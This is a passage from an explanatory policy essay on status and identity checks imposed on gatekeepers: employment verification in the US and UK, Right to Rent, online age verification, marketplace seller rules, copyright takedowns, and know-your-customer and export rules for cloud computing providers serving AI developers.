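Many employers skip the E-Verify check in states that require it. The Washington Examiner's *Businesses often ignore E-Verify* (2015) reported that in 2014 employers ran about 58% of new hires through the system in Arizona, 57% in Alabama, 54% in South Carolina and 44% in Mississippi. The estimates came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of E-Verify, which put the average in the four states at about 56% for the second quarter of 2017. Employers in industries with more unauthorised workers are less likely to enrol, so the check is probably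 missing where it would identify the most unauthorised workers.

Arizona has fined only three companies for employing unauthorised workers since its law took effect, according to the Migration Policy Institute. Federal agents arrested over three times as many employees as employers in workplace operations between 2005 and 2023, and the federal government has prosecuted fewer than 15 employers in most years since 1986.

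Over the same 19 years, federal civil and criminal fines averaged $33.6 million a year. The institute estimates that the country had more than 9 million unauthorised immigrant workers in 2023, including some with temporary work permits. Dividing the average annual fines by that number gives less than $4 per worker. An employer who saves $1 an hour on a full-time worker gains about $2,000 a year. These averages are crude, and a firm that gets caught can lose far more, but they explain why some employers would take the risk.

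Fear of large penalties tends to make banks refuse too many people, but employers' responses vary more. An employer who depends on unauthorised labour has a reason to accept any document that looks passable, while one with plenty of applicants can avoid trouble by turning away someone with an accent or an unfamiliar permit. Employers under the same duty can therefore hire many unauthorised workers and still reject lawful ones.

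Federal contractors may have more to lose than other employers, because the government can cancel their contracts or bar them from new ones. In November 2026 the Department of Homeland Security and the agency that manages federal purchasing wrote to 1,579 contractors that appeared to be breaking the E-Verify rule. These firms held more than $53 billion in contracts, according to *DHS and GSA Flag $53 Billion in Federal Contracts Potentially Noncompliant* (Newsroom America, 2026). *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown* (Betz and Mizell, 2026) reported that the firms had until 16 December to respond. Some may turn out to have complied. The rule dates from 2009, so the government took about 17 years to check on this scale.

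E-Verify does not always protect even conscientious employers from criticism. The police department of Old Orchard Beach, Maine, hired an officer whom E-Verify had cleared but who lacked valid permission to work. A Homeland Security spokesperson called the department's reliance on the system "reckless". The case also shows a limit of checking status only once, since permission can end after someone is hired. In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew temporary permission from large groups of immigrants, leaving employers unsure which of their workers could stay.

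### Larger fines in Britain

British employers face a stricter rule. Since February 2024 the Home Office, the interior ministry, has been able to fine them up to £45,000 for each unauthorised worker, or £60,000 if they have broken the rules before. It does not have to prove that the employer knew the worker was unauthorised. But an employer who carried out the prescribed check correctly can have a "statutory excuse" against the fine, as Business Quarter's *Right to Work rules change for employers* (2026) explains. The excuse does not protect an employer who knew.

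British law makes employers strictly liable for hiring people without permission to work, with a safe harbour for those who carry out the check correctly. British employers have a much stronger reason to check than American ones, because they cannot avoid the fine by pleading ignorance if they skip it. But when an applicant's documents are unfamiliar, hiring someone with a British passport may seem safer than risking a mistake in the check.

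Until recently the duty covered employees but not most gig workers. Delivery riders are often independent contractors who may send a substitute, and some rented their accounts to people without permission to work. The delivery companies introduced selfie checks to confirm that the rider was the person registered, but the law did not require them to check riders' permission to work. Since 1 October 2026 employers' checks have also covered gig, agency and contract workers, according to *Right to Work changes in new Home Office draft, coming 1 October* (Croft, 2026), an article from a company that sells identity checks. The change makes it harder in Britain to avoid checks by becoming self-employed, as workers did in Arizona, though people can still work for cash.

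Extending the duty also means checking many more people. Veriff, another company that sells checks, says in *UK Right to Work checks are live* (2026) that an automated check takes less than a minute and that delays arise when a case needs manual steps. If so, the people delayed will mostly be those whose documents the software cannot handle.

In September 2025 the government announced a national digital ID that everyone starting a job would have to use to prove their right to work. It dropped that requirement in January 2026 after public opposition. It still planned to make the checks digital, but workers could use other proof, such as a passport with a chip. In June 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Business and civil society leaders brought together* (2026) that the government was recruiting outside leaders to help deliver the digital ID. Burt (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers grapple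 with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* that by September certified private checks were close to becoming mandatory, while lawmakers were still debating the design of the government's digital wallet.

A digital ID could help employers detect borrowed identities if they had to compare the worker's face with an official photograph. It would not stop an employer who skips the check. It could also cause employers to start refusing lawful workers who lack a smartphone or whose official record is wrong.

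### Landlords and the Right to Rent

Britain has applied the same idea to housing, which gives another way to test whether status checks cause discrimination. Under the Right to Rent scheme, landlords in England must check that adult tenants have permission to live in the country. The scheme began with a trial in the West Midlands in December 2014 and covered all of England from February 2016. A landlord who lets to someone without permission can now face a penalty of up to £10,000 per occupier, or £20,000 for a repeat breach. Landlords who followed the prescribed steps are excused from the penalty, as employers are.

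The Home Office tested the trial with mystery shoppers and found no major difference in whether white and ethnic-minority shoppers could get accommodation, although landlords and agents more often asked the ethnic-minority shoppers for extra information. In 2017 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity that opposes the scheme, published its own test, in which fictional tenants asked about advertised homes. White and ethnic-minority citizens fared about equally well if they said they had a British passport, but ethnic-minority citizens did worse than white citizens if they had no passport.

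A landlord who simply disliked ethnic minorities would probably have treated them worse in both cases. Minorities did worse only when they had no passport, which suggests that some landlords were worried about the check and used ethnicity to guess who might fail it. This matters to many citizens, since about one in six residents of England and Wales had no passport at the 2011 census. The charity also surveyed a small sample of about a hundred landlords. Of these, 51% said the scheme had made them less likely to consider foreign tenants, and 42% said it had made them less likely to consider anyone without a British passport.

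The charity took the government to court, and in March 2019 the High Court ruled that the scheme breached human rights law because it caused landlords to discriminate. The court also found that the government had not shown that the scheme helped control immigration enough to justify the discrimination. A year earlier, the independent inspector of borders and immigration had concluded that the scheme had "yet to demonstrate its worth".

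The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in April 2020. It accepted that some landlords discriminated because of the scheme, particularly against people who had neither a British passport nor a name that sounded British. But it held that the scheme was a justified way to pursue a legitimate aim. Parliament had not told landlords to discriminate, most landlords could comply without doing so, and equality law already forbade it. A tenant rejected through such discrimination can sue the landlord, but first has to find out why the landlord chose someone else.

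## Platforms' duties to check users and sellers and remove content

Lawmakers have given platforms duties to keep out users who are too young, find out who is selling goods, and remove illegal content. Unlike a landlord, who checks a few tenants a year and usually meets them, a large platform deals with millions of people it never meets, so software does most of the checking.

### How a website checks someone's age

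Most of the new laws on age checks require more than ticking a box that says "I am over 18". *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) compares three stronger methods: submitting an identity document, having software estimate age from a face, and presenting a digital credential.

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and often takes a selfie, which software compares with the photo on the document. The document gives an exact date of birth. But people without documents can't pass, and everyone else has to trust whoever runs the check with a copy of theirs.

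Facial age estimation needs only a selfie. Software estimates the person's age without identifying them, and the estimate can be several years out. In its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, therefore recommends setting a "challenge age" above the legal limit, as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID. Anyone the software estimates to be younger than the challenge age has to prove their age in another way.

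Suppose software's guesses of users' ages follow a bell curve around the true age, with a standard deviation of three years. A site that admits everyone who looks 18 or older will let in about 25% of 16-year-olds and turn away about 25% of 20-year-olds. If the site sets a challenge age of 23, so that anyone who looks younger needs a second check, only about 1% of 16-year-olds will get in without one, but about 84% of 20-year-olds will need one. These numbers are invented, and good software may do better, but any challenge age shifts the burden onto young adults, especially those without documents.

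With a digital credential, or token, another company checks the person's age once and issues a signed statement that they are over 18. The site verifies the signature and doesn't need to see a name or date of birth. In a well-designed system, the issuer doesn't learn which sites the person visits. Tokens are the best of these methods for privacy, but people have been slow to adopt them. Digital identity services, some of which offer reusable checks, handled only 2% of the completed checks on the pornography sites Ofcom studied. One provider dropped these services after a week because users gave up partway through.

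### Britain's age checks

The UK's Online Safety Act requires sites that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. This duty has applied since January 2025 to sites that publish their own pornography and since July 2025 to sites where users post material. The second group must also use these checks for content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, unless they ban such content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

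The 32 services Ofcom studied completed more than 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. On average, the checks found about 58% of users to be adults. The other 42% included children and adults whom the software misjudged, though some of those adults may have passed a later check. Ofcom cannot separate these groups, so the rate of false refusals is unknown.

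Ofcom also tracked the devices of a panel of children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography site. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met an age check and left. Half of the children who visited these sites, or 4% of the panel, went to sites that displayed pornography without checking age, while the rest visited only sites with checks. One 14-year-old boy had visited only Pornhub, the largest pornography site, before the duty took effect, but visited 25 different sites afterwards.

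The boy had plenty of options. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had age checks and ten blocked British visitors, but 26 did neither. Visits to the sites that complied had fallen sharply, while ten of 17 sites without checks had gained visitors. A site can therefore profit from breaking the law until Ofcom catches it. Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of the services then added checks or blocked British users. It had also fined seven providers up to £1.35 million each.

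The share of children who encountered harmful content on social media did not change in the months after July 2025. Some platforms guess users' ages from their behaviour, and Ofcom has serious doubts about how well this works. Five others ask for an age check only when someone opens adult material, and 2% to 5% of their active users completed one in any month. This approach spares most adults the risk of being wrongly refused, but it protects children only if the platform has labelled the adult material correctly.

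In June 2026 the government announced that it would also bar under-16s from certain social media services. It expects the restrictions to start in spring 2027.

### American age laws and where users went

Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check ages in January 2023, and 24 other states followed. Texas's law covers sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. A site that fails to check ages faces penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors gain access.

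The Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry, argued that the Texas law violated adults' right to see lawful material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. The majority accepted that the age check burdens adults but considered the burden incidental. It applied "intermediate scrutiny", under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The dissenters wanted the stricter test that courts usually apply when a law restricts speech because of its content.

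*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google search data to study how users responded to state age-verification laws. It applied the synthetic control method, which economists had also used to study Arizona's E-Verify law. After three months, searches for the largest complying site had fallen by 51%, while searches for a large site that did not check ages had risen by 48.1%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state, had risen by 23.6%. These percentages have different starting points, so they cannot be added up to give the overall effect on viewing, and they measure searches rather than visits.

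Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured viewing time directly, using a panel of about 550,000 American internet users whose computers and phones recorded the sites they visited. For every 100 hours that people spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions:

- 50 hours were on sites that ignored the law
- 30 hours continued on the blocked sites through VPNs
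- 10 hours moved to sites that ignored the law
- 10 hours stopped

The law therefore affected only half of the viewing time, and four-fifths of that half continued in some form, which is a large displacement. But Pornhub blocked everyone in most of these states instead of checking ages. Its adult users there had no lawful way to use the site, so they had more reason to use a VPN than people in Britain, who could pass an age check with a selfie.

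The panel also included only adults, whom the laws were not meant to keep out, so the ten hours that stopped are closer to a measure of harm to lawful users than of success in protecting children. Brown and his co-authors think the behaviour of 18- to 24-year-olds is a useful guide to that of teenagers. Younger children may be less able to get around a block. In Ofcom's research, 5% of children said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people, though others may have done so without admitting it.

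Lawmakers could respond by restricting VPNs, and some are already discussing it. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that this would also affect employees who use VPNs to connect to company systems. If governments instead required every device to check ages, they might be tempted to ban people from installing open-source software without age checks.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

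Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million. Children and their parents face no penalty.

The platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, an announcement from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. That number makes the rule look more effective than it was, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones. In eSafety's surveys of children, the share of under-16s with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% just before or around the start of the rule to 42.1% three months later, according to *Early days Early Insights* (2026).

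EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that 81.5% of children in the later survey said they had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks. The rule covers only accounts, and many sites let people watch videos without logging in. The survey has no comparison group, and some children may have hidden an account they knew they should not have, so the true fall in the share with accounts could be smaller than ten percentage points.

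"Reasonable steps" is a negligence standard, and eSafety has found it hard to enforce. In March 2026 it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Showing that children still have accounts is not enough to win in court, since a careful platform will also miss some. MLex (2026) reports that in August eSafety told a Senate inquiry it was unlikely to succeed because it could not compel platforms or age-check companies to hand over key documents. The inquiry was considering a bill to strengthen eSafety's powers and double the maximum fine.

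The government was nevertheless preparing to sue the five platforms in October, according to The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026). On 3 November the High Court began hearing two constitutional challenges to the rule, one from the forum Reddit and one from a rights group. Both rely partly on the constitution's implied freedom of political communication, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

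### Age checks in the app store

Some American states want app stores to check ages, so that each app doesn't have to. Apple and Google run the main stores, and two companies are easier to supervise than thousands of websites. Texas's App Store Accountability Act requires a store to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something inside one. Utah and Louisiana passed similar laws in 2025. California's law instead relies on the age someone enters when setting up a device. This method collects less data, but the age is easier to fake.

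A district court blocked the Texas law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. The Fifth Circuit appeals court lifted that order on 4 June 2026, and the law took effect immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to reinstate the block. The Fifth Circuit has since heard arguments about whether the law is constitutional. Sellers (2026) reported in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* that the answer may depend on how the judges define an app store.

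This law affects far more lawful activity than the pornography laws do. An adult who fails the check could lose access to a weather app or a Bible app as well as to adult material. The law also can't stop anyone from opening a website in a browser.

### The Discord leak

Age checks also create records that thieves want. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an intruder had gained access to data held by a customer service contractor and may have obtained images of government IDs from about 70,000 users. The contractor reviewed appeals about age, so many of these users had probably sent their IDs to contest a judgment that they were too young.

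Users the software misjudged therefore faced a risk that others didn't. Discord could have reduced that risk by deleting each image as soon as it decided the appeal. But a platform that deletes everything may struggle to prove to a regulator that it checked properly. Keeping only a signed result, as a token system can, would reduce the risk to users and still give the platform evidence of the check.

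### Checks on marketplace sellers

Online marketplaces make it easy to sell stolen, counterfeit or dangerous goods under a false name. The US INFORM Consumers Act, which took effect in June 2023, requires marketplaces to identify "high-volume" sellers. These sellers make at least 200 sales of new or unused goods to American consumers, and earn at least $5,000 from them, within 12 months.

Once a seller crosses that threshold, the marketplace has ten days to collect a bank account number, a tax number and contact details, and another ten to verify them. If the seller earns $20,000 or more a year on the platform, buyers must be able to see the seller's name and contact details, although someone who works from home can keep the street address private. The marketplace must suspend sellers who still do not provide the information after a warning. Listings must also offer a way to report suspicious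 activity.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states enforce the Act, and each violation can cost a marketplace more than $50,000. In September 2025 the shopping platform Temu agreed to pay $2 million in the FTC's first case under the Act. The agency alleged that Temu had not given shoppers some of the required details about sellers or a proper way to report suspicious ones. An inspector can see such failures by opening the app. It is much harder to find a thief who spreads sales over several accounts to keep each below the threshold, as launderers do with cash deposits.

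The European Union has a broader rule in Article 30 of its Digital Services Act, which has applied to most platforms since February 2024. Marketplaces must collect information from every professional trader, whatever their sales, before the trader can sell to EU consumers. This includes a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent, payment details, any trade register number, and a promise to sell only lawful goods. The marketplace must make "best efforts" to check that the details are reliable and complete, for example in official databases, but it doesn't have to guarantee that they are true or inspect the goods. Small marketplaces are exempt. Private individuals who sell their own belongings are also exempt, which gives dishonest traders a reason to pose as private sellers.

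A marketplace that breaches the EU's Digital Services Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In June 2025 the European Commission legally bound AliExpress, a Chinese-owned marketplace, to a set of promises it had made, including better tracing of traders. At the same time, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that AliExpress had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its site.

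We cannot tell from either case whether fewer people now buy stolen or unsafe goods. Counting verified sellers would not show this either, because a fully identified seller can still sell counterfeits. The checks should make such a seller easier to sue or prosecute, but that is less useful when the seller is in a country whose courts will not help.

### Copyright notices

Platforms often learn about users' illegal content from the people it harms. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 relies on such complaints. Its safe harbour protects a hosting service from damages if the service promptly removes a file when the copyright owner sends a notice about it. The service must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, but it doesn't have to monitor what users upload.

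The service can remove the file without deciding whether the complaint is right. The user may respond with a counter-notice, and the service can then restore the file after 10 to 14 business days without losing its protection, unless the owner sues. To send a counter-notice, the user has to give the complainant a name and address and agree to a court's jurisdiction. Few people will do this to restore something like a holiday video, so the process is less fair in practice than in theory.

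Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield measured how often takedown requests are mistaken or doubtful in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They randomly sampled more than 1,800 requests from a public archive of 108 million made over six months. Copyright owners' software had sent most of the requests to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the sample, the material clearly did not match the work that the owner complained about, as when two songs had similar titles. At that rate, about 4.5 million requests in the archive would be mistaken. Another 28.4% of the sample were of doubtful validity for other reasons, such as a possible fair use or a description too vague to identify the work.

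Some doubtful requests may be valid, so the true error rate lies between about 4% and a third. In a smaller sample of requests about Google Image Search, 70% were questionable. One person had sent many of these, but even without that person's requests, more than a third were questionable. Google rejects some faulty requests, so not every error led to a removal. Smaller services told the researchers that they often removed material even when they doubted the complaint, because they could not afford a lawsuit.

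Like banks, hosts have a reason to remove too much, since a host that wrongly keeps an infringing file risks damages of up to $150,000 per work. The law lets users sue people who knowingly send false notices, but when error-prone software sends a false notice, the sender rarely knows it is false.

### Services that closed after the 2018 trafficking law

Congress provided no such safe harbour in the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) of 2018. The law made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. It also removed part of platforms' immunity from lawsuits over what users post, so that trafficking victims could sue them.

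Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its American personals section in March 2018, before the president had signed the bill. It said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most people who used the section to look for a partner had nothing to do with trafficking, but Craigslist could not cheaply tell them apart from traffickers, and it earned nothing from the free advertisements. Reddit also banned several groups related to sex work.

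FOSTA's benefits were harder to find. GAO reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new crime it created in only one case, and that no court had awarded damages to a victim under it. Prosecutors already had other laws, and had used them to seize Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, days before FOSTA took effect. GAO also found that the market had scattered and that some sites had moved abroad, which made it harder for investigators to get evidence about traffickers and find victims. Part of this was due to the seizure of Backpage rather than to FOSTA. The closure of Craigslist's personals is clearer evidence of over-refusal, because the company gave the law as its reason.

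### Cox v. Sony

An internet provider is even less able than a website to separate good uses from bad. It can disconnect a customer who shares music illegally, but that also stops the customer's family from using the connection for email and schoolwork. If the customer is a university or a hospital, thousands of people may lose access.

Sony and other music companies sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve customers whom they had repeatedly accused of piracy. They cited more than 163,000 infringement notices and pointed out that Cox disconnected people who failed to pay their bills, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). A jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court ordered the damages recalculated but still held Cox liable for contributing to the infringement.

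On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. It held that a provider contributes to copyright infringement only if it intends its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or designed its service for it. Grokster, the file-sharing company that lost in 2005, had encouraged its users to infringe. Cox sold ordinary internet access, and knowing that some customers used it to infringe did not make it liable.

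All nine justices agreed on the result but not on the reasoning. Justice Sotomayor would have left room for other kinds of secondary liability, according to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a summary by AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers.

The ruling gives providers much less reason to disconnect people based on accusations. It also lets a provider keep a customer it knows to be a persistent infringer and go on collecting the monthly fee. Copyright owners can still sue the infringer, but they turned to gatekeepers because such lawsuits are slow and expensive.

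Hosts also risk less by ignoring notices, because the liability that the 1998 safe harbour shields them from has shrunk. Most will probably keep removing files, because they may still face other copyright claims and removal takes little effort. The decision interprets copyright law, so it does not stop legislatures from imposing explicit duties, as Texas has done for app stores.

### What a wrongly blocked person can do

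The rights of a person whom a platform blocks by mistake depend heavily on which duty led to the mistake.

| Who is blocked | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| British adult who fails an age check | Often another method or a manual review | Some sites offer no real appeal |
| American marketplace seller | Ten days to supply missing details before suspension | The marketplace judges its own decision |
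| American accused of copyright infringement | Counter-notice | Invites a lawsuit |
| EU user whose post or account a platform removes | Reasons, a free appeal and outside review | The outside decision is not binding |

Fifteen of the services Ofcom studied said they offered an appeal with customer support or a manual review. Another 15 let users try a different method, and two only let them retry the method they had failed. Trying another method may work for someone with a passport, but not for an adult who looks young and has no documents. Only six services could tell Ofcom how many appeals had succeeded.

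In the United States, users have little recourse when a platform removes a lawful post or closes an account. Courts have generally dismissed their lawsuits, because federal law and the First Amendment protect a platform's choices about what to carry.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users much more. When a platform restricts a post or an account because of illegal content or a breach of its own rules, it must explain the facts, the rule it applied and whether software made the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. Traders suspended under Article 30 can also use this complaints system, which small platforms don't have to run.

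A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. According to the European Commission, these bodies overturned 52% of the decisions by Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. People mostly pursue cases they expect to win, so this figure doesn't show how often platforms are wrong overall. The bodies reviewed only about 1,800 disputes, while the platforms made millions of decisions.

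These rights apply to restrictions on what users post or how they behave, so they are a poor fit for someone who fails an age check before posting anything. An adult in Paris whom a face scan mistakes for a 16-year-old may have a weaker claim under the Act than a user whose insult the platform deleted.

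## Duties on companies that rent out computing power for AI

A cloud provider that only needs to find customers who could train a frontier model has an easier task than a large platform, which has to judge millions of users who each bring in very little money. Few organisations can afford that much computing power, and their orders are very large. Researchers have therefore proposed making cloud providers check these customers. In November 2026 the US government introduced a duty of this kind for data centres abroad.

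### What a cloud provider can see

From its rental records, a cloud provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done:

number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to single out the largest training runs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that speed. At that rate, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip per hour. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for the same period can't come close to 10²⁶ operations, so the provider can rule that customer out using only its billing records.

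Providers can also learn something about the type of work a customer is doing. During training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange data. Once the model is finished, separate copies can answer users' requests independently, a process called inference. Training and inference tend to produce different patterns of network traffic and power use. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and co-authors argue that providers already have most of this information and can use it to distinguish large-scale training from inference without reading the customer's files.

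But the provider can't tell from these signals what a model is for. Training a model to write software for a bank may look the same as training one to break into the bank's systems. A provider can also monitor only the developers who rent its chips. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so a duty on the provider would make them check themselves.

### Proposals for checks above a threshold

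Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023) proposed adapting banks' customer checks for cloud providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A provider would verify the identity of customers whose computing exceeded a threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would adjust the threshold over time to cover only frontier developers.

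They see two advantages over restricting chip sales. The government could control how much computing power a customer gets, and the provider could suspend access at any time, whereas a chip is hard to get back once shipped.

The scheme would also close a loophole in US export rules. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips to China. BIS (2023) says the aim is to limit China's military modernisation and surveillance. A Chinese company that could not buy these chips could still rent them in another country.

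A high threshold also makes providers less likely to refuse customers to avoid the cost of checking them. The bank in the earlier example spent $60 to check a customer who brought in $100 a year. A customer who rents 760 H100s at $2 an hour pays about $13 million a year, so the provider could spend $50,000 investigating the customer's owners for less than half a percent of that income.

Heim and co-authors describe four roles for cloud providers. As securers, they would protect AI models and data centres from theft. As record keepers, they would tell policymakers who is using large amounts of computing power. As verifiers, they would check customers' activities, for example whether a customer who reports a small training run is really doing a large one. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who broke the rules.

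Providers already do much of what the first two roles require, because they have to protect their equipment and bill their customers. Verification is harder, since the provider has to learn enough about the work without exposing the customer's secrets. Enforcement raises a conflict of interest that banks seldom face, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers and also compete with them. They could use the duty as an excuse to question or delay a rival.

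### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

The US government's first attempt to impose such duties targeted hacking rather than AI. Foreign hackers rent American servers because their traffic then looks domestic, and they can abandon a server before investigators trace it. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities.

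President Biden's October 2023 order added a second duty. Providers would have to report when a foreign customer used their service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own technical test, the order applied the duty to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations on a sufficiently powerful cluster of machines.

In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. US providers, and foreign companies that resold their services, would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. If the customer was a company, they would also have to identify its beneficial owners, as banks do. They would have 15 days to report a covered training run.

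The customer checks had no size threshold, so they would have applied to someone in Kenya renting a small server for a website as well as to a company renting 30,000 chips. Providers would also have had to question American customers to establish that they were not foreign. The industry objected that the checks would be expensive and could drive customers to foreign competitors. It also argued that serious hackers would get past them with stolen identities, as some unauthorised workers do with E-Verify.

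The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on training runs but left the 2021 order in place. The government imposed its next duty on data centres through export law.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS had said in a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore give a Chinese company remote access to chips that nobody could ship to China without a licence.

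The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it even though BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

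Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to move them within or between foreign countries, if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives certain customers a significant volume of computing power. Those customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. BIS decides applications case by case.

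The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental itself, so Wiley thinks it narrows the old opinions without overturning them entirely. But the duty still applies after the chips are sold. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents most of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this applies even if the firm holding the chips had no part in the original export.

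Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The US government can stop the owner of chips in Malaysia from buying more, even though it cannot switch off the ones already there.

### What 12 million units means in chips

A volume of computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The Commerce Department's October 2023 chip rule calculates a chip's TPP from its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, and the number of bits in each operation:

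TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

For the H100, this gives a TPP of about 989.4 × 16 = 15,830. The chip can do twice as many 8-bit operations, so using those gives the same result. The threshold of 12 million is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 standard eight-chip servers. The definition excludes the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip certain zeros. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them would reach the threshold.

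The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and BIS has now formally rescinded, was looser in this respect. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, it exempted shipments of up to 26.9 million units a year to one recipient. That is about 1,700 H100s every year, whereas the new threshold applies to the total capacity that a data centre provides.

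The threshold is also far lower than the one in Biden's 2023 order. At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations set as the threshold in that order. The 2023 order aimed to identify the largest training runs, while the new rule also covers much smaller ones and the everyday running of finished models.

The rule's effect depends on whether it counts customers together or separately. Ten Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold jointly but not separately. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing provided to "companies", while Wiley describes it as applying to computing provided to "an entity". Morrison Foerster urges the industry to comment on how BIS adds up computing power. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious data centre operator will count all such customers together and turn some away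 earlier than it may need to.

### Five more countries and the exemptions

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS believes these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there may end up somewhere they should not. It can add other countries to the list, and threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

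Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, as long as the required monthly reports are filed. So an American cloud provider can send chips to its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one to buy the same chips. The exemption does not let the American provider rent computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company.

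The duty concerning data centres' customers has a different exemption, for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. But a customer can switch the same chips from running a recommender system to training a language model, and an identity check cannot reveal the change. To apply the exemption properly, a data centre would have to verify what its customers are doing, which is the hardest of the four roles that Heim and co-authors describe.

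The November rule and the 2024 proposal cover different providers and customers:

| | January 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chip exporters and data centres abroad |
| Which customers | All foreign customers | Large customers based in, or owned from, China and other listed countries |
| What the firm must do | Identify them and report large training runs | Obtain a licence or limit their access |
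| Status | Not finalised before the 2023 order's revocation | In force |

### Who must know about a customer's parent company

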